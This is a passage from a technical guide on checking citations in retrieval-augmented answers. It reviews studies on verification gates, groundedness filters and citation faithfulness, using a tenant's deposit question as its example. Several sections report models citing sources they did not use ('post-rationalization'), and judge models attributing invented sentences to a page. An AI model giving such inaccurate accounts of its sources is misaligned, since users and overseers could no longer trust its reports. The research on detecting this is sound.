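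The repair step carries its own risk. It compares the model's quotation with passages in the cited document by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the similarity is at least 0.7, the software replaces the quotation with the document's wording. This corrected a quotation in which a model had written "culturally responsive" where the document had "culturally responsible". The same error made constrained decoding start again.

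Suppose, however, that the model gives the tenant a deadline of 45 days and misquotes law-4 as "The landlord must return the deposit within 45 days", when the real sentence has 30. The two versions share 7 of 9 distinct words, a similarity of 0.78, so the software would insert the correct quotation next to the incorrect claim. The exact rule above would have blocked the draft. An operator who uses repair should at least exclude changes to numbers and to words like "not".

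### Citing while writing or afterwards

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during generation with adding citations afterwards. They used four datasets, and ran nearly all the methods with Llama 3.1 8B. ALCE has questions with short passages, LongBench-Cite has questions with long documents, REASONS has sentences from scientific papers, and FEVER has factual claims to verify.

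"Coverage" in the study is the share of reference citations that appear in the response. It doesn't measure how many statements have a citation. "Correctness" is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, so it falls if a response includes wrong citations or omits right ones.

| Dataset | Coverage, during | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, during | Correctness, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
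| ALCE | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that citing during generation favours precision and citing afterwards favours coverage. The coverage claim is well supported, since citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets. The precision claim depends on FEVER. On ALCE, the dataset most like a housing office's questions, citing afterwards did better on both precision and coverage.

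The FEVER figures are also hard to reconcile. A harmonic mean of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, but coverage was 27%, and the paper defines coverage in almost the same words as recall.

Two library experts checked 100 cases for each combination of method and dataset. The cited sources supported every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written during generation. Citations to sources outside the reference collection appeared in 37% and 41% of responses, respectively. These averages include methods without retrieval, so a RAG system with a closed list of sources should do much better. Retrieval had a larger effect than citation timing, raising the correctness of generation-time citations on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

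Citing afterwards probably scores higher because a second step can compare a finished sentence with every passage, while the other method makes the model choose a source while writing. But the second step may attach a suitable source to a sentence that the model wrote from memory, so the citation is not evidence that the model used the passage. The tenant can still verify the sentence, which may be enough for the office.

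### Building sentences from chosen sources

In GenerationPrograms, a method from Wan and colleagues, the model picks the evidence before it writes a sentence, which reverses the usual order. The model first writes a short program in which each line builds one sentence of the answer by paraphrasing, shortening, merging or copying numbered source sentences. Separate model calls then carry out these operations, and the software cites the source sentences used in each result. For the tenant, one line might paraphrase the sentence in law-4 that sets the deadline. Any line about interest would also have to name a source sentence to build from.

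The table compares this with asking GPT-4o for an answer with citations. The test uses 948 questions from ASQA and 45 from LFQA, a set of questions with long answers.

| | ASQA, direct | ASQA, program | LFQA, direct | LFQA, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences without a citation | 25.8% | 0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Attribution recall | 63.2 | 91.6 | 46.8 | 91.1 |
| Attribution F1 | 62.7 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 94.4 |
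| Answer correctness | 44.0 | 41.0 | 39.4 | 32.3 |

Attribution recall measures the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations, and attribution F1 combines it with the precision of the citations. Both measures rose sharply, and every sentence had a citation. Wan and colleagues report that answer correctness fell by 2% on ASQA and 7.1% on LFQA, although their own figures for ASQA differ by three points.

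The program's lower LFQA score probably results from the measure, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer. When a language model judged correctness in a version of the test with sentence-level citations, the scores were almost equal (87.5 for the direct method and 86.7 for the program). Two people who rated 25 pairs of answers on a five-point scale preferred the program's, by 4.3 to 3.8. The program's lower ASQA score is harder to explain this way, because that measure counts exact matches with the right answer.

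Much of the improvement in recall comes from adding missing citations, because an uncited sentence counts as a failure even if the passages support it. On LFQA, the direct method cited sources for 60% of its sentences and had a recall of 46.8, so citations supported roughly 78% of the sentences that had them, compared with 91% with the program. If the uncited sentences were as well supported as the rest, adding citations accounts for about 31 of the 44 points gained, and better support accounts for the other 13. By the same rough calculation, adding citations accounts for 22 of the 28 points gained on ASQA.

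Even this method can produce unsupported sentences, because a model carries out each operation and may add information that isn't in the source sentences. According to an entailment model, the source sentences supported the results of 95.5% of operations on LFQA and 85.8% on ASQA. The method also took 12.7 seconds per LFQA answer, compared with 3.7 for the direct method. The method suits the housing office's factual answers better than questions that require several steps of reasoning, which Wan and colleagues say are outside its scope.

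### Whether asking for citations reduces unsupported claims

None of these results shows whether telling a model to cite makes it invent less. The instruction might lead the model to look for evidence before writing each sentence, or it might only add citation markers to the same sentences.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, using two simple prompts as baselines for its own method. The first told the model to base its answer strictly on the context. The second gave the same instruction, numbered the context and asked for citations at the end of supported sentences. A third baseline contained only the question, and the published comparison has no scores for it. The study therefore can't show what happens when a model gets passages but no instruction.

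The evaluation measured faithfulness in two ways on three datasets. Two automatic scorers estimated how well the context supported each answer. A language model also compared answers in pairs, and its verdicts produced a chess-style rating, in which a higher number means fewer hallucinations.

| Model | Faithfulness, context only | Faithfulness, with citations | Judge's rating, context only | Judge's rating, with citations |
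|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.6 | 60.5 | 1493 | 1424 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 77.4 | 1536 | 1485 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.5 | 81.6 | 1502 | 1443 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 1477 | 1477 |

The study is inconclusive because the automatic scores for Llama and Qwen rose while the judge's ratings fell. For DeepSeek, the automatic scores rose and the judge's ratings stayed level. For Mistral, both measures fell, and the drop in automatic scores was sharp.

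Neither measure is ideal. The judge checked only for altered facts, such as a changed number, and false connections between facts. It did not check for statements with no basis in the context, such as the claim about interest. The citation prompt also numbered the context, so any difference could come from the numbering. All four models are also old.

Copying had a clearer effect. Another prompt had the models select relevant sentences and arrange them into an answer without rewriting them. Average faithfulness was between 87.7 and 91.7 for all four models, and the judge preferred these answers to both baselines in every case. Copied text naturally scores higher with the automatic scorers, and the answers read less smoothly. Still, the results suggest that making a model quote its sources may reduce unsupported claims more than making it cite them.

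Other studies hint that requiring citations helps. In *Cite Before You Speak*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that generating citations improved grounding by 13.83% in an Amazon shopping assistant, according to automatic measures they built. Torkian and Zhou's university assistant made fewer unsupported claims when a citation was required, but their sample was too small to rule out chance.

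Yeginbergen and colleagues also ran their questions without the citation instruction, and most answers scored lower. On BioASQ's factual questions, for example, the score was 36.7 without citations and 42.2 with them. But the score on yes/no questions without citations was only 38.6, worse than a coin toss would usually score. Something else probably went wrong in that condition, so it's a poor baseline. The scores also measure agreement with a reference answer, which a model can reach without support from the passages.

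A model can also stop making unsupported claims without citing anything. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 1B, after fine-tuning on dialogues with citations, had a measured hallucination rate of 0% in English but produced no citations. It had learned to give vague replies that avoided specific facts. Removing the step that verifies citations from *VeriCite* (2025) badly damaged citation quality but hardly changed the correctness of its answers, so the two can evidently vary separately.

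Requiring more citations may make answers less accurate. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of web research agents, the providers whose models cited most had the lowest factual accuracy. OpenAI's models produced the most citations and scored between 39% and 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 cited more selectively and scored 77%. The paper suggests that models confuse passages more easily when they draw on many of them. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that citing more caused the errors, but it is a reason to watch for padding when every sentence must have a citation.

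There is too little evidence to rely on the instruction alone. It may help some models, but tests have measured both positive and negative effects, and none isolates the instruction well. The case for forced citation is stronger when the software applies a rule to the result, because the software can use each citation to find the passage to compare with the sentence, and the tenant can use it to see where to look.

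The housing office could test the instruction's effect on its own model with fairly little effort. It could have the model answer the same 200 questions from the same numbered passages with and without the request for citations, remove the citation markers, and have staff count unsupported statements without knowing which prompt produced each answer. Staff should also count how many parts of each question the answer addresses, so that a vague reply isn't mistaken for an improvement.

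## Checking citations before the answer is released

Once each sentence in a draft cites a passage, the orchestrator can compare the sentence with that passage. All the checks in this section run at the gate before release. The check that takes the least compute is a lookup in a list, and the one that takes the most uses a language model to read the passage and judge whether it supports the sentence.

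### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures describe how well a draft's citations work. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define citation recall as the share of factual statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Suppose the model drafts four sentences for the tenant:

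| Sentence | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit. | law-4 | Full |
| The landlord may deduct for damage, and the deposit may not exceed one month's rent. | damage, law-2 | Half from each, full together |
| The landlord does not owe interest. | law-2 | None |
| The tenant can file a complaint. | none | None cited |

Citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. The last sentence counts against recall because the draft doesn't cite the retrieved passage that supports it. Precision is 75%, because three of the four citations count. If no single citation supports a whole sentence but its citations together do, each one that supports part of it counts. If the model had not cited law-2 in the second sentence, recall would be 25% and precision 33%.

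A rule that every sentence needs support requires 100% citation recall. Citation precision matters less for this check, because an unnecessary citation wastes the tenant's time but doesn't weaken the support for the answer.

Citation recall and precision don't measure whether a draft answers the question. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) got almost perfect citation scores by returning the top passage as the answer and citing it. Users' impressions can't replace these measures. When Liu and colleagues audited four commercial search engines in early 2023, recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%, and answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations.

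### What each check can establish

| Check | Input | Output | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage ID | Cited ID and list of retrieved IDs | Yes or no | Almost none | Passes a real passage that doesn't support the sentence |
| Word overlap | Words of the sentence and the passage | Score from 0 to 1 | Almost none | Passes a changed number, blocks a paraphrase |
| Embedding similarity | Vectors for both texts | Cosine | One run of a small model | Passes a different claim on the same subject |
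| Entailment model | Passage and sentence | Probabilities that the passage implies, contradicts or leaves open the sentence | One run of a classifier | Misses evidence in long or combined passages |
| Language-model judge | Passage, sentence and instructions | Verdict, often with a reason | One or more model calls | Accepts a passage because it is on topic |

The ID check is the same lookup as in the deposit policy. Leonard, Stimpson and colleagues (2026) plan such a "no phantom citation" check for a portal to archived interviews in *Use of an AI-Based Tool (Human Experiences and Reflections Data Connector)*. The software must look up the ID only among the passages retrieved for the current question. If it searched the office's whole collection instead, the model could guess the ID "law-5" and the citation would pass, even though the model never received that passage.

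Word overlap is the share of a sentence's distinct words that also appear in the cited passage. Barua and colleagues write it as

overlap(s, e) = |Tₛ ∩ Tₑ| / |Tₛ|

where Tₛ and Tₑ are the sets of distinct words in the sentence and the evidence. Suppose the draft says "The landlord must return the deposit within 14 days" and the source has the same sentence with 30 days. The draft has eight distinct words (the, landlord, must, return, deposit, within, 14, days), and all but "14" appear in the source. The score is 7/8, or 0.875, so the false sentence passes any ordinary threshold. Ignoring common words such as "the", "must" and "within" lowers the score only to 4/5. A threshold strict enough to block this sentence would also block most paraphrases.

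Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better but is unlikely to catch the wrong number, because both sentences are about the deadline for returning a deposit. Barua and colleagues' system accepts a validly cited sentence if its overlap score is at least 0.10 or its similarity score is at least 0.40, so the 14-day claim would pass on overlap alone.

An exact rule can catch it by requiring every number in a sentence to appear in the cited passage:

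```rego
numerals(text) := {n | some n in regex.find_n(`[0-9]+`, text, -1)}

numbers_match if {
    every sentence in input.draft {
        some passage in input.passages
        passage.id == sentence.cites
        count(numerals(sentence.text) - numerals(passage.text)) == 0
    }
}
```

The rule blocks the 14-day sentence because law-4 contains no "14". The sentence would pass if the same passage also gave tenants 14 days to dispute a deduction. Comparing the sentence with a short quotation instead of the whole passage makes such accidental matches less common. The rule also misses "two weeks", and it wrongly blocks a correct calculation whose result is not in the source.

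An entailment model or a judge can detect that 14 days contradicts 30 days, however the draft is worded. Gao and colleagues used the entailment model TRUE to measure citation recall and precision automatically. It agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision.

If a sentence has several citations, the software has to join the passages before running the entailment model, because each may support only part of the sentence. *ALiiCE* (2024) notes that the combined text can exceed the model's maximum input, so the software truncates the evidence. It also describes a sentence with two citations, one supporting the whole sentence and the other only half. Gao and colleagues' measure counts the second citation as redundant, although a reader might find it useful. A gate that blocked drafts for low precision would penalise this harmless citation.

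### AtomCite: verify, then repair

*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines judging models with a fixed policy for acting on their verdicts. The system checks answers about long documents, many of them scanned. Each claim in an answer cites a page.

Ordinary software first splits the answer into claims and extracts the page number attached to each. It then fetches the cited page and up to two pages on either side. One model call checks the claim against the page's text, extracted by optical character recognition (OCR), and another checks it against an image of the page. A citation counts as correct only if the cited page supports the claim. If it doesn't, the system searches the neighbouring pages for a better one to cite.

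Software then merges the results. If the text and the image flatly disagree, it marks the claim as inconsistent. In milder disagreements the image prevails, because OCR often misses stamps, handwriting and the structure of tables. The policy then selects an action:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The cited page supports the claim | Keep |
| Only a neighbouring page supports it | Change the page number |
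| No page checked supports it, or the cited page contradicts it | Remove the claim |
| Text and image conflict, or the model gives no verdict | Keep and flag |

The last row follows from the principle that a system should never silently delete content because of uncertainty. An office with a deny-by-default policy would withhold the claim instead.

Qian and colleagues tested the system on 928 claims. Of these, 318 had correct citations, 362 cited the wrong page, and the rest were fabricated, partly supported or altered in a name or number. Rejecting every citation would be 65.7% accurate. The table shows results with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, along with two classifiers.

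| Method | Accuracy | Correct citations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a general entailment model | 72.8% | 81.4% |
| HHEM, a specialised hallucination detector | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| AtomCite, text only, with a stronger OCR engine | 87.7% | 69.8% |
| One direct prompt to the judge | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| AtomCite, text and image | 93.7% | 90.4% |

The full system reached 93.0% with both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers had only the OCR text, so their scores partly reflect poor scans. An office with clean digital text would probably gain less from the images.

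The other ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, are more relevant to such an office. Splitting claims into smaller facts and requiring support for each lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, because errors on individual facts added up. Widening the search from one neighbouring page on each side to five made the page corrections less precise. It didn't change accuracy, as expected when only the cited page determines the verdict. Changing the rule for resolving disagreements had the largest effect. When Qian and colleagues replaced the preference for the image with a rule that took the more pessimistic result, accuracy fell to 86.3% and the system accepted only 65.0% of correct citations.

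The repair policy raised citation precision from 34.3% to between 87% and 90% and kept about 92% of correct claims. CiteFix, which can replace citations but not remove claims, reached 50.3% precision. RARR, which edits the text but cannot change the cited page, reached 36.8%.

The starting precision was low because the researchers had inserted errors into two-thirds of the claims. Suppose instead that 5% of 1,000 claims have bad citations. At the rates measured with Gemini, the policy would act on about 48 of the 50 bad ones but fail to keep about 78 of the 950 good ones. In 111 of the 362 cases where the page number was wrong, the policy would also delete a claim that the document supports, because the right page lay outside the search window. Qian and colleagues recommend that a person review removals when the stakes are high.

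The system also caught 97.3% to 98.6% of 1,909 citation errors that models had made on their own, and it wrongly rejected 5.4% to 12.3% of 450 correct citations. Every error it missed was a case of partial support. Two people reviewed the 608 automatic labels that the full system disputed and agreed that 72.9% were wrong. Before that review, checking text alone had appeared to work better than the full system. An office that evaluates its checks against automatic labels could therefore choose the worse check.

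AtomCite cost about 2.4 cents per claim with Gemini, or roughly 10 cents for a four-sentence answer. A single direct prompt cost 1.8 cents per claim.

### When the passage is on topic but not on point

Legal arguments are harder to check than the forms, letters and tables in AtomCite's tests. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, replacing the cited case in some and changing only the page number in others. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited material supported the proposition.

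The models caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case. When the citation named the right case but the wrong page, they caught 37% to 61% of errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, the correct page said that statements must be analysed in context, while the substituted page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the substituted page and attributed to it a sentence it didn't contain. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 errors that Verma examined included a similar invented justification. A judge model's explanation is therefore weak evidence that it found support, and an auditor should check any words the explanation quotes.

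Verma then wrote a stricter prompt. It told the model to check that quoted words appeared in the text, to judge the specific page instead of the general topic, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. These are some of the results for court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages caught, original prompt | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Correct citations rejected, original prompt | Correct citations rejected, stricter prompt |
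|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |

In court opinions, the stricter prompt raised the share of errors caught more than it raised the share of correct citations rejected for 13 of the 14 configurations. Verma's conclusion that the prompt made models more sceptical but not more selective is therefore too harsh. But correct citations usually far outnumber wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 citations had the wrong page, the prompt would make Gemini 3.1 Pro catch about 6 more of them but also reject about 26 more correct ones.

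Some test cases are mislabelled because a substituted page can support the claim by chance. Legal analysts agreed with the labels 84% to 88% of the time. The models are also not the newest, though newer or larger models did not always do better in the study.

An exact check would have caught many of these errors with less computation. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 failed to flag a wrong page and the proposition included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page. The housing office should therefore run its lookup, quotation and number rules first, and send a judge only the sentences that pass.

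### Groundedness filters in commercial products

Cloud providers sell ready-made versions of the support check, usually called groundedness or grounding filters. Their documented thresholds look alike but measure different things:

| Provider | What the score measures | Documented threshold | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | How well the sources support the whole response | 0.7 in an example | Blocks more responses |
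| Google Cloud | Confidence that a source supports a claim | 0.6 by default | Gives fewer but stronger citations |
| OpenAI | Confidence that the text contains an unsupported claim | 0.7 in an example | Flags fewer responses |

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes one score for grounding and another for relevance to the question. Operators can set each threshold from 0 to 0.99 and choose whether a low score blocks the response or is only reported. The service evaluates all the sources together, so it doesn't check each sentence against the passage it cites. When an application streams its answer, the relevance check can flag it after the user has seen it.

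*Check grounding with RAG* describes a Google Cloud service that treats each sentence as one claim and requires the whole claim to be supported. For the film *Titanic*, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" fails because only Winslet was in it. The service responds in under half a second and skips sentences that need no evidence, such as "Here is what I found." Its overall score is roughly the share of claims that are supported, so an answer with nine supported sentences and one invented sentence could score about 0.9. An office that requires support for every sentence would need the separate scores that the service can return for each claim.

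OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* uses a language model to compare the text with a document store, and flags a problem when the model's confidence that there is one reaches a set threshold. Raising this threshold makes the filter more lenient, whereas raising AWS's threshold makes its check stricter. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* warns that its model-based check depends strongly on how well the model follows the checking prompt, and suggests purpose-built detectors when the model follows it poorly.

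Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* returns only a verdict of grounded or ungrounded in its fast mode. According to Microsoft, the detector is a language model fine-tuned for entailment. An optional feature also rewrites errors. In one example, the source text is "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the service changes a draft's 5% to 4.5%. The correction fixes the number but leaves out the date, so a reader could mistake an old rate for the current one.

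### What to do when a sentence fails

The orchestrator can also have the model write the draft again, delete the sentence, show the passages themselves or abstain.

Regenerating once is often the best first step, because the model can correct a wrong number or find the right citation and keep the rest of the answer. Barua and colleagues' system also regenerates when the model refuses despite strong evidence, so the gate can correct some false refusals as well as block bad drafts. But each attempt gives an unsupported claim another chance to pass. If a check misses such a claim 10% of the time and the model repeats it in the second draft, the chance that it gets through rises to 19%, assuming the two checks err independently. The model may also keep the claim and change only the citation.

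Deleting the sentence needs no further model call and preserves the supported parts, but it can change what the remaining text means. Consider this invented draft:

> The landlord may keep part of the deposit. This applies only to damage that the tenant caused.

If the second sentence fails because the model cited the wrong passage, deleting it leaves a much broader claim. Deletion can also change what a word refers to:

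> The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit. The tenant has 60 days to file a complaint. This period starts when the tenant receives the landlord's decision.

Without the middle sentence, "this period" refers to the landlord's 30 days. Rerunning the same citation check may not catch the problem, because it might assess the remaining sentences separately and find support for each. A judge would have to compare the whole shortened answer with the passages. The office can reduce the risk by having the model put each condition in the same sentence as the rule it limits, and by deleting only sentences that answer a separate part of the question.

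Showing the raw passages avoids new unsupported claims, since the model writes nothing. This works well when the passages contain the answer but the model keeps misreporting it. But the tenant has to interpret legal text, and an outdated leaflet is just as misleading. The office should label the passages as search results so the tenant doesn't mistake them for a checked answer.

If no supported part of the answer can stand alone, the safest response is to abstain on the whole question. In the tenant's case, the deadline can stand alone because it doesn't depend on whether the landlord owes interest, so if the claim about interest fails twice, the orchestrator only has to replace that sentence with the refusal message.

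## Whether the model used the source it cites

The checks before release compare a sentence with a passage, but they don't show how the model arrived at the sentence. Suppose the model learned the 30-day deadline in training, writes "The landlord has 30 days" from memory, and then cites law-4 because that passage agrees. The citation is valid and the passage supports the sentence, so the draft passes every check, even though the model might have written the same thing if law-4 had given a different number.

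Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this "post-rationalization" in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful if the search returned the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage had a causal effect on the statement. The first two conditions are citation validity and citation support. The third concerns how the model produced the statement, which can't be seen in the finished text.

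In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document says the capital is Berlin, and another says Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that already knows the answer might cite the first document because it agrees with that answer, or the second because it contains the word "Berlin". A support check can catch the second citation, but it can't show whether a model that cites the first document used it or answered from memory.

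### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the problem. If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the input should not change it, provided the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They used questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages.

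The model first answered each question with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase. In the housing office, this would mean adding "30 days" to the end of the complaints leaflet and checking whether the model cites that leaflet for the deadline.

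The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was a random document, and in 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else. The widely quoted 57% is the share of cases in which the model wrongly cited a deliberately altered passage that it had judged relevant but not cited. The paper's abstract can be misread as saying that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

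### A controlled repeat with search agents

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. They ran the model on the same passages without the planted words and subtracted the rate at which it cited the passage anyway. They also tested whether reinforcement learning makes citations more faithful by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers.

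In one case, the baseline model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the article was still in the input.

The table shows how often the citation moved to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited before. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages and RAGTruth uses web pages.

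| Dataset | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the baseline's result as about one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits the rates on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven.

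Rewarding correct answers brought no detectable improvement, which makes sense because the rewards never depended on which passage an agent cited. The only difference from the baseline clearly larger than chance was R-Search's increase of 3 points on RAGTruth. However, the study could have missed improvements of less than about 7 points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training.

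The control doesn't explain why these rates are so far below 57%. Its rate is zero by design for passages that were retrieved but not cited, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model gives its original answer. For random passages, the control rate was only 0.2%.

Differences in setup are a better explanation. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original citation to add the altered passage. Wallat and colleagues also appear to have counted only cases where the old statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63–70% of the time. Counting every case could lower their 57% to about 36–40%, still far above 14%. The models, planted phrases and search methods also differed, and neither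 study shows how much each of these contributed.

Neither figure measures how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. A model that answers from memory and then reliably finds the best matching passage would pass the test. Conversely, an altered passage contains some of the answer's words, so a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this second possibility but did not check by hand how often it occurs.

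The experiment also flags many citations that a support check could reject. For example, the cartoon summary doesn't establish who played the Joker in the film, even with the four extra words. The results give more support to the idea that models choose citations partly by matching words than to the idea that fully supportive citations are often unfaithful.

### What happens inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of this behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that stated the answer and once with an unrelated fact. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation or end the sentence.

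Many parts of the network contributed to citing. Disrupting certain ones removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring any one of them recovered little. In an important early step, the network matched the name in the question with the same name in the document. Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was identical in both runs.

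Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow matching and may run in parallel with producing the answer. The first claim is well supported for this test, but the test made matching unusually useful because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A passage that names Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder case. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't show that the two processes are separate.

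An operator could also ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what such a report depends on, using four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After the model had answered, they removed or replaced the document in its stored internal state, then asked whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge. These changes never altered the report. The report changed every time when they replaced the stored state for the question and answer with the corresponding state from a run that used a different document.

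The report therefore depends on a trace left while the model was answering, so it is more than a guess made afterwards. But the trace may record that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. The housing office needs to distinguish the two when law-4 and the model's memory both say 30 days. The experiment also used only runs that began with the expected answer and report, so it doesn't show how accurate such reports are in general.

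Internal signals can detect some bad citations. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, measured four signals in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B as each model wrote a citation:

- how closely the citation's internal representation matched the source text the model was attending to
- how much attention went to the first token of the input, which may help the model combine information
- how strongly the layers associated with stored knowledge changed the model's internal state
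- whether those changes pointed in the same direction as the changes from attention

The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715 for the 3B model and 0.737 for the 8B model. For the 8B model, it caught about 69% of bad citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were bad. A gate that blocked every flagged citation would therefore block about two good ones for each bad one.

These labels also measure whether the source supports the claim, not whether the model used the source. Dassen and colleagues counted a citation as bad if the source didn't support the claim, so a supportive citation added from memory counted as good. Correct citations even came with stronger activity in the layers associated with stored knowledge. Operators can already check support from the text, without access to the model's internals, and *FACTUM* doesn't compare its detector with such checks.

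A more direct test is to remove a passage and run the model again. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case where a model correctly said that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited exactly the right two documents. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. This test needs an extra model call for each passage, and its result can be ambiguous. If the answer stays the same without law-4, the model may have used its memory, or another passage may have given the same deadline.

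### When support is enough

A tenant who opens law-4 and reads that the landlord has 30 days has what they need, wherever the model got the number. The same is true if a reliable check before release confirms that the passage supports the whole sentence. This convincingly answers the worry about faithfulness when judging a single finished answer. Rejecting a supported sentence because the model could have produced it without the passage would only add false refusals.

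Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the system will do next. Suppose the city shortens the deadline from 30 to 21 days and the office updates its collection. A model that had been using the text of law-4 will now give the new deadline, while one that had been relying on its training may still give 30 days and cite the new law. Before the change, both would have given the same answers and passed the same tests. A good support check would block the outdated answer, but the tenant would then get a refusal instead of the new deadline.

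Estimates of how often models keep a memorised answer vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites one older experiment in which models kept it 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage, and another in which models followed fluent contrary evidence 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. In *Task Matters* (2025), models did worse when the supplied text contradicted what they had learned, even when the task was to rely on that text. But Ahmed and colleagues' models followed up-to-date guidance in nearly every trial, so models would probably follow a clearly written new law in most cases.

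A slightly different question can expose the same weakness. Suppose the 30-day deposit rule covers only apartments, and a tenant asks about a rented shop. A model answering from memory may still say 30 days and cite law-4, although that passage limits the rule to apartments. A support check can miss the error if the drafted sentence says only "The landlord has 30 days", because the check may not compare the sentence with the question. The office would learn little from testing only common questions that the model can answer from memory.

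The office can test for both problems before launch by editing copies of its passages. It could change 30 days to 21 in law-4, remove other passages that state the deadline, and see whether the answer changes. It should repeat this with other numbers, conditions and exceptions. This test doesn't prove that any particular citation is faithful, but it measures how often answers follow the documents, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

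### Whether readers check

The argument that a cited source only needs to support the answer assumes that someone checks whether it does, and readers seldom do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025 and found that only about 1% of visits to pages with one of Google's AI summaries led to a click on a cited source. The study counted only the first three sources, and many of the searches probably mattered less to the user than a deposit would.

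People also check few references when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a small study with 12 students and nine chatbots. Students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate its answers, which had either no citations, relevant citations, or links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, where checking meant hovering to see the web address. When they checked random citations, they trusted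 the answer no more than one without any.

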